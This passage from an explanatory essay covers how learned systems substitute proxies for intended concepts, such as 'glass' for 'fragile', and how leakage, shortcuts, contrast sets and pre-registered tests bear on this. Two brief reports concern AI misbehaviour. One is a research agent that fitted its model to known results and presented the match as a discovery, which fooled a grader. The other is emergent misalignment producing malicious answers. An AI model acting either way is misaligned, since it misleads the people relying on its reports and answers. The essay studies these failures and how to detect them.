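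In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) give the best evidence that a learned input can add something. They trained a small model to carry out seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting them or adding 1 to each, and then froze it. They taught it two further operations, each through a new word made of 20 vectors. On unseen combinations of a new operation with known ones, the model was right 85% of the time for one new operation and 72% for the other. It could also combine the two new words, which had been trained separately, and did so much better than when it learned both operations from examples in the prompt.

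One of the two operations, which turns odd digits into 0 and even digits into 1, was not very new. It changes 472 to 101. The model already knew how to add 1 to each digit, which gives 583, and then turn odd digits into 1 and even digits into 0, which also gives 101. The other operation moves the last digit to the front, so 937 becomes 793, and no combination of the seven known operations does that. Still, the model had read a great deal of text before it learned any of these operations, and moving a digit is close to copying one. The result shows that a new word can express a procedure the model had no ready name for, but not that the word added a computation the network couldn't already perform.

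### Fodor's argument and Carey's reply

Philosophers and psychologists have long debated the same question about people. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a truly new concept by testing hypotheses. To learn "fragile" this way, a child has to guess that the word applies to things that break easily. A child who can make that guess already has the concept, or at least the parts to build it from. By testing the guess, the child learns only which concept the word expresses. Fodor concluded that the basic concepts, from which people build the rest, must be innate.

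The psychologist Susan Carey replied in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) that children can build concepts they could not express before. Her main example is counting. Children first learn "one, two, three, four, five" as a list of sounds. The words start as placeholders, and children learn how they relate to one another before learning what they mean. Separately, children can keep track of up to three or four objects at once. Over many months they learn which small sets go with the first few words, and then they notice that the next word in the list always goes with one more object. This gives "seven" a meaning that neither the list nor the ability to track a few objects could have provided. Defenders of Fodor object that a child who notices the pattern must already be able to think "one more".

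Training a word in a frozen model closely resembles the learning that Fodor described, because the network's response to every possible embedding is fixed before training begins, and training only searches for the best embedding. A fixed network can still combine its existing representations in ways that no other word does, just as a fixed vocabulary allows new sentences. The new token starts out as a placeholder, as in Carey's account. In her account, though, the learner's other representations change along with the new symbol, which freezing the model prevents.

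A family's idea of careful handling probably combines things that a large model already represents, such as breakability, value and what a container holds, so a new word could express it. But a new word could not make up for a missing input, such as how much an object gives when gripped.

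## Why a system learns a proxy, and how training can prevent it

Whether a family teaches "fragile" with labels, code or a new word, its examples will usually fit other properties too. Take an invented set of 100 objects from one kitchen:

| | Glass | Not glass |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 38 | 2 (ceramic plates) |
| Sturdy | 1 (a toughened-glass pan) | 59 |

The rule "it is glass" gives the right answer for 38 fragile objects and 59 sturdy ones, so it scores 97%. But it is wrong about every ceramic plate and every toughened-glass pan. In a second kitchen with 20 wine glasses, 20 ceramic plates, 10 toughened-glass pans and 50 things made of steel or wood, the rule scores 70% and misses half of the fragile objects. Testing it on more objects from the first kitchen would not reveal this weakness, because they would come in the same mix as before.

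Training rewards a network for lowering its average error. Once the network has found "it is glass", everything else it could learn about fragility would improve its answer for at most 3 objects in 100. Glass is also easy to see, while fragility depends on thickness, material and how the manufacturer treated it. The correlation between the two properties in the first kitchen is

(38 × 59 − 1 × 2) / √(39 × 61 × 40 × 60) ≈ 0.94

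where 1 would mean that they always occur together.

### Concepts that predict one another

Researchers have measured the effect of such correlations most thoroughly in *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict named concepts from an input and then predict their answer from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) uses the example of a knee X-ray, x. One part of the network, g, estimates concepts such as bone spurs from the X-ray, and another part, f, turns them into a severity score for arthritis, so the prediction is f(g(x)). If the network misses a bone spur, a doctor can correct that concept and f will recalculate the score. For a kitchen robot, the concepts might be "fragile" and "heavy", and the answer might be how hard to grip. The training data include a label for every concept, so researchers can check the network's prediction of each concept separately.

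In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) studied the part of a concept-based model that predicts concepts. They generated images of two to four solid shapes and trained networks to recognise six kinds of shape, including a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). They varied how often these two appeared together in training, then tested the networks on images where all the shapes appeared independently of each other. Accuracy for the torus stayed high, but accuracy for the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9. At a correlation of 1, it was 43.1%, compared with 99.5% for the torus. The networks had learned the shape that was easier to recognise and used it as a proxy for the other. An ordinary test set, with the same correlation as the training data, did not reveal the fault.

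With less training data, a weaker correlation between the two shapes was enough to worsen results for the icosphere, partly because fewer images showed one shape without the other. A family's examples probably have the same weakness. The first kitchen, for example, has only three objects that are either fragile but not glass or glass but not fragile.

When a network fails to learn one concept, it can also become less accurate on others. When the cube always appeared with the torus, the networks did not learn the cube, and their accuracy for the cylinder fell to 77.2%, although the cylinder was not correlated with either shape. Cubes and cylinders probably share visual features that training no longer rewarded enough for the networks to learn. Training a separate network for each concept raised the cylinder's accuracy by 21.1 percentage points but left the cube's almost unchanged.

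### Looking at the wrong part of the input

Heidemann and her co-authors also edited photographs of birds. When they removed a bird's bill, a network still confidently predicted the bill's colour, length and shape, and when they removed the whole head, it still predicted two of the three. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues studied this kind of failure systematically in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2025). They define a concept's *local region* as the smallest part of the input that determines whether the concept applies. A predictor respects *locality* if changes outside that region do not affect its prediction.

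On bird photographs, blacking out the relevant body part changed the predicted score by an average of 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blacking out an unrelated part changed it by 0.107, so the predictor depended on the relevant part only slightly more than on an unrelated one. In one example, the network still predicted the colour of a tail that the researchers had covered, probably by inferring it from the head and body. The difference was larger for photographs of everyday scenes, where the score changed by 0.144 for the relevant part and 0.095 for an unrelated one.

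Correlation in the data explains much of this. Suppose a predictor has s clues from other concepts. Each clue is present with probability at least β, and when present it indicates the right value with probability at least 1 − α. Raman and colleagues show that a predictor can then ignore the concept's own region completely and still have an error of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ

if the clues occur independently. Six clues that are each present half the time and right 98% of the time give an error of at most 0.02 + 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.036. A kitchen has plenty of clues to fragility outside the object itself, such as the cabinet it stands in or the felt pad beneath it. A robot that relies on them will mishandle a wine glass left among the saucepans.

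Removing the correlations does not fully solve the problem. The researchers also trained networks on simple images where the shape in one position gave no information about the shape in another. The networks predicted every concept correctly. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging change to the pixels outside a concept's region, they could move that concept's score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. This test is harsh because no camera would produce such images. Still, it shows that the networks had not learned to ignore the rest of the image, and little in the training data would have taught them to.

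### Pressure from the final task

A concept bottleneck model also has to get its final answer right, which can distort the concepts. In *joint training*, the network minimises

λL_c + L_y

where L_c is the error on the concepts, L_y is the error on the answer, and λ sets how much the concepts count. If the concepts leave out something the answer depends on, the network can lower L_y by hiding the missing information in the concept scores. This is called *leakage*.

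Suppose a robot should use both grippers only for objects that are fragile and wet, but its only concept is "fragile". The first part of its network gives each object a score for "fragile", and the second part uses that score to choose the grip. After the two parts are trained together, sturdy objects score 0.1, dry fragile objects 0.7 and wet fragile objects 0.9. If scores above 0.5 are read as "fragile", every object is labelled correctly. But the score also shows whether a fragile object is wet, and the second part uses this difference to decide when to use both grippers. If someone correctly confirms that a dry wine glass is fragile by setting its score to 1, the robot treats the glass as wet and wrongly uses both grippers.

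Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two scores for leakage. The *concepts-task leakage* of concept i compares how much its predicted score ĉᵢ and its true value cᵢ tell about the answer y:

CTLᵢ = max{0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)}

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer in bits, and I is how much of that uncertainty the concept removes. In the example, one object in four needs both grippers, so H(y) is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether an object is fragile removes 0.31 bits, or 38%. The leaky score removes all 0.81 bits, so the leakage is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

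*Interconcept leakage* measures how much more two predicted concepts tell about each other than their true values do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max{0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))}

In the paper's medical example, a tumour's grade describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage describes how far the cancer has spread. Doctors need to assess grade and stage separately, but the two are correlated, so a network's score for grade may partly reflect stage.

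Leakage may not show up in concept accuracy at all. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that predicted 99.3% and 99.5% of the concepts correctly and gave almost equally accurate answers. They then replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones. The first model did as well as a final layer trained on true concepts, but the second did 30.1 percentage points worse. Across six datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, though the lowest correlation was not quite statistically significant.

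The researchers also tested what causes leakage:

- **Too little weight on the concepts.** Leakage fell as λ rose, but never to zero. With λ above about 10, the models often learned the task badly.
- **Missing concepts.** After the researchers removed about a third of the concepts, leakage rose in eight of nine comparisons.
- **A final layer that is too simple.** If the answer depends on a combination of concepts that the layer can't express, the network works the combination into the concept scores. This raised leakage in seven of nine comparisons.
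- **Concept scores that can carry too much.** A yes-or-no concept needs one bit, but an unrestricted number or a long list of numbers can hold much more.

Training the two parts separately and rounding each concept to 0 or 1 prevents leakage, but lowers accuracy if concepts are missing. A model can also have a low leakage score without using its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the model with the lowest scores, close to zero on both measures, bypassed the concepts and predicted its answer from the image.

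### Concept labels from another model

Labelling every concept in every image takes a lot of work, so many developers now have a vision-language model do it. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested what this does to the concepts. In one task, the model had to say whether a computer-generated image contained a red capsule, using 42 concepts for colour, size and shape. With correct concept labels, a concept bottleneck model scored 0.99 on the answer and 0.99 on the concepts. A model trained on labels from CLIP, which matches images to text, scored 0.96 on the answer but only 0.31 on the concepts. (Guessing should score about 0.5 on the measure they used for concepts, so the exact figure is hard to interpret, but the gap is large.)

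The quality of the labels varied greatly. The object detector Grounding DINO labelled bird features with 97% precision and 90% recall, but its precision on the computer-generated shapes was only 18%. For birds, the concepts trained on its labels were by far the best of those trained on machine labels. The vision-language models were small or fairly old, and newer ones would probably label better. But better labels alone would not remove leakage, which also occurred in the models trained on human labels. Across 75 trained models, those with more leakage tended to give more accurate answers (a rank correlation of 0.64), so developers who choose a model by the accuracy of its answers may favour leaky ones.

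### Can leakage be harmless?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary. Lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage has to ignore useful information. In a bird identification test with 22 concepts, a version of the model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A version that also used 500 unlabelled numbers identified 73.3%, and it predicted the concepts almost as well as the version without leakage.

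He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* requires the additional numbers to contain all the information about the answer that is in the input but not in the concepts. *Localisation* requires each concept's information to be in the number a person changes to correct that concept. In the gripper example, the network would store wetness in a separate number, so the woman could set "fragile" to 1 without changing what the network has stored about wetness.

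To encourage this, he adds a term, L_int, to the training loss. It is the error on the answer when every concept has its true value. Correcting the concepts in the large model raised accuracy when it was trained with this term, but barely helped otherwise. The model trained with the term also relied on much the same concepts as the one without leakage. For each bird species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, compared with 4.5 for two leak-free models trained from different random starts.

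Critics' three main objections to leakage are that it makes corrections unreliable, hides the model's reasons, and invites shortcuts that fail in new situations. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general. He responds to the objection about hidden reasons by arguing that even a leak-free model can explain its answers only partly if its list of concepts is incomplete. This is true, but people can at least see how badly a leak-free model does without the missing concepts. If a leaky model answers well, a family might not notice that their list lacks something important.

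In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, published in October, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) answered the argument about corrections. Their co-authors include Espinosa Zarlenga and one of the researchers behind the two leakage scores. The group proves that even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, correcting a concept to its true value can increase the error by any amount.

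Correcting a wrong concept score can do harm. Suppose a robot sets its grip force by the formula 10 − 4 × fragile − 4 × ceramic, where "fragile" is a concept and "ceramic" is an unlabelled number. It grips a steel bowl with a force of 10 and a wine glass with 6. The network wrongly scores ceramic plates as 0 for fragile, but the ceramic term makes up for the error, so the force is 6, which is right. Correcting "fragile" to 1 lowers the force to 2, and the plate slips out of the gripper.

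Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that benign leakage does not by itself make a model respond well to corrections, because that also depends on the final layer. The experiments, which tested his remedy, therefore add more to the dispute than the proof does. The remedy, L_int, covers only the case where someone corrects every concept. A model with 50 concepts has 2⁵⁰ possible sets of corrections, and people will usually correct only a few concepts. Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting all the concepts slightly reduced the average error, but in 91.2% of the orders the error at some point rose above its level before any correction.

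Their own remedy is another term, L_mono, which penalises any increase in error when one more concept is corrected:

L_mono = average of max{0, error after the correction − error before it}

Training estimates this average from randomly chosen corrections. With both terms, the share of orders with a harmful stage fell to 51.4%, and the average size of the worst harm fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy on the birds stayed at about 78%. The remaining harm was tiny on average, but we can learn little from an average over thousands of images about a single failure, such as a robot dropping a plate.

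The choice depends on what the model is for. If people only need accurate answers and occasional corrections, separate numbers for the missing information are reasonable, as long as training includes partial corrections. If people need to know whether the robot has learned "fragile", the extra numbers make that harder to check, because good behaviour may come from them instead of from the concept.

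### When correct answers leave the concepts open

Sometimes people label only the final answers, not the concepts, and rely on known rules to determine the concepts. Suppose a robot should use both grippers if an object is fragile or heavy, and people train its network by labeling many objects with whether to use both grippers. A network that swaps the two concepts, calling heavy objects fragile and fragile objects heavy, will always give the right answer, because the rule treats the two concepts alike. When people later add the rule "put nothing on top of fragile things", the robot puts nothing on top of the iron pots but stacks them on the wine glasses.

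In a *reasoning shortcut*, a system gives correct answers that follow the rules but learns the wrong concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses such shortcuts in systems where a neural network recognises concepts and logical rules derive the answer from them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a car that confuses pedestrians with red lights. Both mean "stop", so the car still gets the right answer in training. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) points out that this confusion leads to bad decisions in new situations where the difference matters.

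More data of the same kind does not help, even if every answer is correct. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that, in general, the answers alone are not enough to identify the right concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rules. Suppose a network is trained on pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 3, given only the rule that each pair adds up to 3. Then 0 always appears with 3, and 1 with 2. Eight ways of giving each digit a different label satisfy the rule, and seven of them are wrong, including the one that swaps 0 with 3 and 1 with 2.

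A few concept labels can break the symmetry. If someone labels a single 0, only two possibilities remain, and labelling a single 1 leaves only one. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) builds on this idea, using one labelled image per digit. Similarly, one wine glass labelled "fragile, not heavy" would stop the robot from swapping "fragile" and "heavy". But fragile things vary more in appearance than handwritten zeros do, so with only a wine glass as an example, the robot could still learn "glass" instead of "fragile".

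### Adding counterexamples

The most direct remedy for a proxy is to train on cases where it gives the wrong answer. If the family adds 20 ceramic plates and 10 toughened-glass pans to the first kitchen's 100 objects, the rule "it is glass" scores only 75%, and the correlation between glass and fragility falls from 0.94 to 0.49. Volunteers in *Agile Modeling* needed 1.7 seconds per image, so labelling 30 photographs at that rate would take less than a minute.

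If new examples are hard to find, training can give more weight to the existing ones. Heidemann and colleagues multiplied the training error by a weight on images that contained only one of two correlated shapes. A weight of 14 would make the three exceptions in the kitchen count as much as 42 ordinary objects, and the glass rule's weighted score would fall from 97% to 70%. In the experiment with shapes, this weight raised accuracy for the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94, which is also the correlation in the kitchen. At a correlation of 0.88, a weight of 12 raised it from 93.4% to 97.0%.

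Weighting worked less well at the higher correlation, probably because it adds no information. If both ceramic plates are blue, the network can fit the heavily weighted plates by learning "glass or blue". Adding ceramic plates in other colours would prevent that. The experiment also had only one correlated pair, and the researchers knew which it was.

Varied training data helps even when nobody has a particular proxy in mind. Raman and colleagues trained networks on different shares of the possible combinations of concepts in their data. They measured how much the score for a concept could differ between two images in which its true value was the same. The difference shrank as the number of combinations grew. With half of the combinations, it was 0.06 for the simple shapes and 0.14 for the photographs. Changes to the training procedure helped much less in a harsher test that altered the images'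 pixels. Stopping early, penalising large weights and training on deliberately altered images didn't reduce the problem much without also lowering accuracy.

The main limit is that people have to think of the exceptions. A family that owns no toughened glass may never realise that the robot has learned "glass". Counterexamples also can't help if the input does not distinguish the cases, as when toughened and ordinary glass look the same on camera.

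### Correcting the system's reasons

A person can also inspect the reason for an answer and correct that reason. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), Teso and Kersting have the system show its prediction for an example and the parts of the input that most influenced that prediction. If the answer is right but the reason is wrong, the person marks the parts that should not matter. The system then makes copies of the example with those parts changed and the label kept, and trains on them, so one correction can produce many counterexamples.

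Suppose the robot classifies a wine glass as fragile because of the felt mat under it. The woman marks the mat, and the system generates copies of the photograph with other surfaces in place of the mat. In the researchers' tests on pictures of clothes, a small patch in the corner indicated the label during training but not afterwards. Corrections like this made the classifier rely less on the patch and improved its accuracy.

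Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez had proposed a different way to use such marks in 2017. They add a penalty to the training loss:

λ Σⱼ Aⱼ (∂/∂xⱼ Σₖ log pₖ)²

Aⱼ is 1 if the person has marked input j as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and pₖ is the predicted probability of answer k. The derivative measures how strongly the predictions respond to a small change in input j, so penalizing it for marked inputs trains the network not to respond to them. *Masked IRL* applies a similar penalty but uses a language model to decide which inputs are irrelevant.

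These methods work well for a mat or a corner patch, which occupy a different part of the image from the object. They help much less when "glass" is the proxy for "fragile", because both properties appear in the same pixels. If the system highlights the wine glass, the explanation looks right whether it has learned "glass" or "fragile". The person would need to see reasons in terms of concepts, such as "fragile because transparent", and be able to tell the system that transparency should not decide the label. A concept bottleneck model can show such reasons, as long as "transparent" is one of its concepts and leakage has not changed what the concept scores mean.

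Highlighted regions can also misrepresent what the network uses, and Heidemann and colleagues warn against relying on them alone. If an explanation does not match what the network uses, correcting it may change the explanation without changing the network's behaviour.

### Training rival hypotheses

Another approach uses the ambiguity to find useful questions. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), by Lee, Yao and Finn, trains one network with several output layers, or *heads*, each of which is a separate hypothesis about the concept. The method has four steps:

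1. All the heads learn to fit the labelled examples.
2. At the same time, they make predictions for a collection of unlabelled examples from the setting where people will use the system. Training penalises the heads if one head's predictions reveal another's, which pushes them towards different rules.
3. The system picks unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree and asks a person to label a few.
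4. It keeps the head that agrees best with the new labels.

In the kitchen, one head might learn "glass" and another "thin and brittle". Both fit nearly all of the 100 labelled objects, but they disagree about a ceramic plate. If the woman says that the plate is fragile, the system drops the first head. With eight heads, three questions could be enough if each answer eliminated half of the remaining heads. The main advantage over collecting counterexamples is that she does not have to think of the plate herself. Lee and colleagues report that the method found heads that used the intended property in image and text tasks, even when the labelled examples did not distinguish it from a proxy.

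The method can choose only between the hypotheses it has found. The heads may differ in ways unrelated to fragility, such as colour, and all of them may be proxies. The unlabelled collection also has to contain cases that separate the concept from the proxy. If it has no ceramic plates or toughened glass, a head that learned "glass" and one that learned "fragile" will label every object the same way. The remaining head may be just the best of several bad ones, so its few correct answers don't prove that the robot has learned the concept.

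### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Sometimes people know which proxy they want a language model to avoid but cannot easily change the training data. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), by Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, offers a method for such cases, based on the finding that models often represent a concept as a direction in their internal activity.

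The researchers first look for directions that matter for the new training data, and a person or another model interprets what each one stands for. They select the unwanted ones. During fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, they remove those directions from the model's activity. If h is the list of internal numbers at some layer and u is an unwanted direction of length 1, the model continues with

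h′ = h − (h·u)u

For example, if h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). The model can't lower its training error by using the removed information, so it has to learn from what is left. After fine-tuning, the researchers stop removing the directions.

They tested the method on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Removing the relevant directions during fine-tuning reduced these answers about tenfold without changing the training data or hurting performance on the task. The method also worked on two other tasks in which an unwanted cue could explain the training answers.

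In the kitchen example, the method would remove the direction for "glass" while the robot's model learns "fragile". The model would then have to rely on other evidence, such as thin walls, which ceramic plates also have. But it could equally learn another proxy, such as a shiny surface. Glass is also real evidence of fragility, so a model that learns without it may do worse on ordinary wine glasses. If the model represents "glass" and "fragile" along nearly the same direction, removing one removes most of the other. Someone also has to suspect the proxy and find its direction, which is much harder than labelling a few ceramic plates.

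## Testing by behaviour whether the concept was learned

A family that has taught its robot "fragile" could test it on more objects from the same kitchen and count the mistakes. This test is weak when a proxy rarely disagrees with the concept. If the robot has learned "it is glass" and this is wrong about 3 objects in 100, each randomly chosen object has a 97% chance of revealing nothing. The chance that n objects all reveal nothing is 0.97ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when

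n > log 0.05 / log 0.97 ≈ 98.4

The family therefore needs to test 99 objects for a 95% chance of finding at least one disagreement. With 20 objects, the robot has a 54% chance of a perfect score.

Accuracy also doesn't show which cases the system gets wrong. If 3% of the test objects are ceramic plates, a robot that learned "fragile" but errs at random 3% of the time scores about the same as one that learned "glass" and gets every ceramic plate wrong.

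### Contrast cases

A *contrast case* is a test case on which the intended concept and a suspected proxy give different answers. A single ceramic plate is enough to expose a robot that relies strictly on "glass". Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, developed the idea for language tasks. They took examples from ten existing tests and made small edits that usually changed the right answer, such as rewriting a few phrases to turn a negative film review into a positive one. They then tested a strong model of the time on each task. Four of the results, on scales from 0 to 100, were:

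| Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Questions that require arithmetic on a text | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Consistency is the percentage of sets in which the model got the original and all its edited versions right. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" modifies "ate", but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" modifies "spaghetti". A model that always picks the verb gets one sentence in each such pair right, so its consistency on these pairs is 0%.

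To check whether the edited examples were simply harder, the researchers tested themselves on four of the tasks, using examples that other team members had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores on those tasks fell by 4.6 to 15.2.

*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) uses pairs of sentences in mixed Hindi and English to test whether a model can distinguish using a misogynistic slur from quoting or condemning it. Simple classifiers scored up to 0.93 but got both sentences right in at most 82% of pairs, whereas a frontier language model matched all 416 labels. Smaller language models still struggle with some distinctions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reached an accuracy of 0.74 on word choices that depend on context, and the 14- and 8-billion-parameter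 versions reached about 0.60.

### How many contrast cases are enough

Suppose the robot gets 30 contrast cases right and none wrong. Its true error rate on such cases could still be as high as the p that solves (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, which is 9.5%. At any higher rate, a perfect result would have had less than a 5% chance. Other numbers of cases without an error give these limits:

| Contrast cases, all correct | Error rate could still be |
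|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single mistake in 30 raises the limit from 9.5% to about 15%.

These limits apply to one proxy at a time, so splitting 30 cases evenly among three proxies gives a limit of 26% for each. They also assume that the cases are independent. Thirty plates from one dinner service are closer to one case than to 30, because a robot that recognises the pattern will get them all right.

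The family of test cases also needs fragile things that are not glass and glass things that are not fragile, since a robot that calls everything fragile would pass a test that used only ceramic plates. If breaking a plate is worse than gripping a sturdy pan too slowly, most of the cases should involve fragile things.

Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes per example for most tasks. At that speed, 30 cases take 30 to 90 minutes, so a household has time to test only a few proxies thoroughly.

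### A test written before the teaching

The family should choose the test cases, and decide what result would satisfy them, before the robot learns anything. Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's answers while writing the cases, because this biases the test towards that model's peculiarities. Someone who has just watched the robot handle ceramic plates well is also likely to leave plates out of the test, assuming the robot has already learned to handle them.

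The test cases must also stay out of the teaching. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an extreme failure in which a research agent already had four temperatures from a chemistry paper. It adjusted its model's parameters until the output matched them to about 0.1 degrees, then presented the match as a discovery. An automatic grader gave it 0.9 out of 1 for agreeing with the paper's conclusion. Less obviously, a family that adds ceramic plates to the teaching examples can no longer use them to test whether the robot is only looking for glass. The family should keep another kind of exception, such as light bulbs in their cardboard boxes, for the test.

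A reasonable order for the work is:

1. List the properties that usually accompany the concept. For fragility, these might be glass, thin walls and a place in the good cabinet. For personal space, they might be plain distance and height above the table. Someone who won't do the teaching may think of others.
2. For each property, find pairs of cases that differ in little else. A crystal wine glass and an acrylic one have the same shape, but only the crystal one is fragile. A mug 50 centimetres in front of a woman's face may be too close when one 50 centimetres to her side is not.
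3. Change the surroundings and leave the object alone. The robot should still treat a wine glass as fragile after someone moves it from its felt mat to a shelf of saucepans.
4. Have the robot act. It should grip the crystal glass more gently than the acrylic one and take a wider path in front of the woman than beside her.
5. Combine the concept with others, and negate it. "Put the things that are heavy but not fragile in the bottom drawer" tests both.
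6. Try borderline cases, such as an egg box with one egg in it, to find out where the robot draws the line.

The pairs in step 2 should change the robot's answer, and the moves in step 3 should not. A robot needs to pass both tests, because one that never changes its answer would get a perfect score on step 3.

The robot can fail at steps 2 and 4 for reasons other than the teaching. The camera may miss the difference between crystal and acrylic, or the gripper may not use what the robot has recognised.

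Negation is easy to test badly, because a robot told "Bring me the things that aren't fragile" can avoid bringing any wrong objects by doing nothing. A better test is to have the robot sort the same objects twice, once for "fragile" and once for "not fragile", and check that it puts every object in exactly one of the two groups. The test also needs several wordings, for the same reason that plug-in evaluation needs more than one sentence pattern.

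People often change their minds about a concept while teaching it, so the solution is to fix only the test cases in advance and leave the labels open. The family can label the cases before the teaching and again afterwards, without seeing the robot's answers, and score the robot against the later labels. The number of changed labels shows how much their own concept changed.

### Correct definitions and potemkin understanding

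A shorter test for a language model is to ask it what "fragile" means. Teachers test pupils this way, and *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why it works for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a few good questions can rule out all the misunderstandings. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give a wrong definition and write wrong haikus. The paper calls a minimal set of such questions a *keystone*.

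A model might misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, so it could answer the keystone questions correctly and still misapply the concept. The researchers call this *potemkin understanding*. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to rhyme when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly judged that its own words did not rhyme.

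In one study, researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that the concept did or did not apply. The models got about 27.5% of the classifications wrong, and failed about 40% of the time on each of the other two tasks. The paper reports the classification error rate as 0.55 because it doubles the rate so that guessing scores 1.

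Requiring the model to both define the concept and classify examples correctly before trusting it helped only modestly. So even after a good definition and a few right answers, a tester should still run the full set of contrast cases.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse than they are. That is fair for classification, but the post also halves the rates for producing and editing examples, which the paper it criticises does not say it doubled. A stronger objection is that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so stating a definition is poor evidence of understanding even in people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that someone can know the rules of chess and still find it hard to play out a few moves in their head.

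The study also had no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but they did not measure how often people make them. This weakens the claim that the models fail in ways no human would. The missing comparison matters less to someone testing a model, because a model's correct definition was a poor guide to whether it would use the concept correctly, whether or not people have the same problem.

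The rates are out of date, since the newest of the seven models was DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but did not repeat the comparison between definition and use. They asked each model to produce something that met a condition and later asked the same model whether its answer met the condition. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement averaged 0.89 when the models checked their own examples of a concept and 0.67 for their own non-examples.

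Checking whether a system agrees with its own examples can't reveal that it has learned a proxy for the concept. A robot that has learned "glass" instead of "fragile" will offer a toughened-glass pan as an example of something fragile, and confirm it when asked. In the study's medical data, the more self-consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes that physicians had identified. That pattern appeared when comparing models but not when comparing concepts within one model, and with ten models, little can be inferred about its cause.

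Other recent tests show that the gap between stating a concept and applying it varies greatly. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model correctly identified people's mental states 99.4% of the time on one benchmark, but it correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required using this knowledge to predict what people would do or judge whether they had acted reasonably. Adding examples to the prompt raised the second figure to 40.0%, and a method that included reminders of the mental state raised it to 51.7%, so the model had some ability that it wasn't using. On another benchmark, the gap was at most 8.5 percentage points. Models can also have trouble with the definitions themselves. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models noticed when a term appeared in the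 wrong context but sometimes rejected correct definitions.

### Searching for the highest score

Planning a path is a much harder test of a learned concept than sorting objects, because the robot chooses the path with the best score from many possibilities instead of handling whatever objects it is given.

Suppose a feature for personal space wrongly gives a perfect score to 1 path in 1,000, where each of these paths passes right in front of someone's face. A test on 100 random paths has a 90% chance of finding no error. But if the planner compares 1,000 paths, the chance that they include at least one bad path is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%, and with 10,000 paths it is almost certain. The planner will then pick a bad path if no acceptable path scores as high, so searching more paths makes this mistake more likely.

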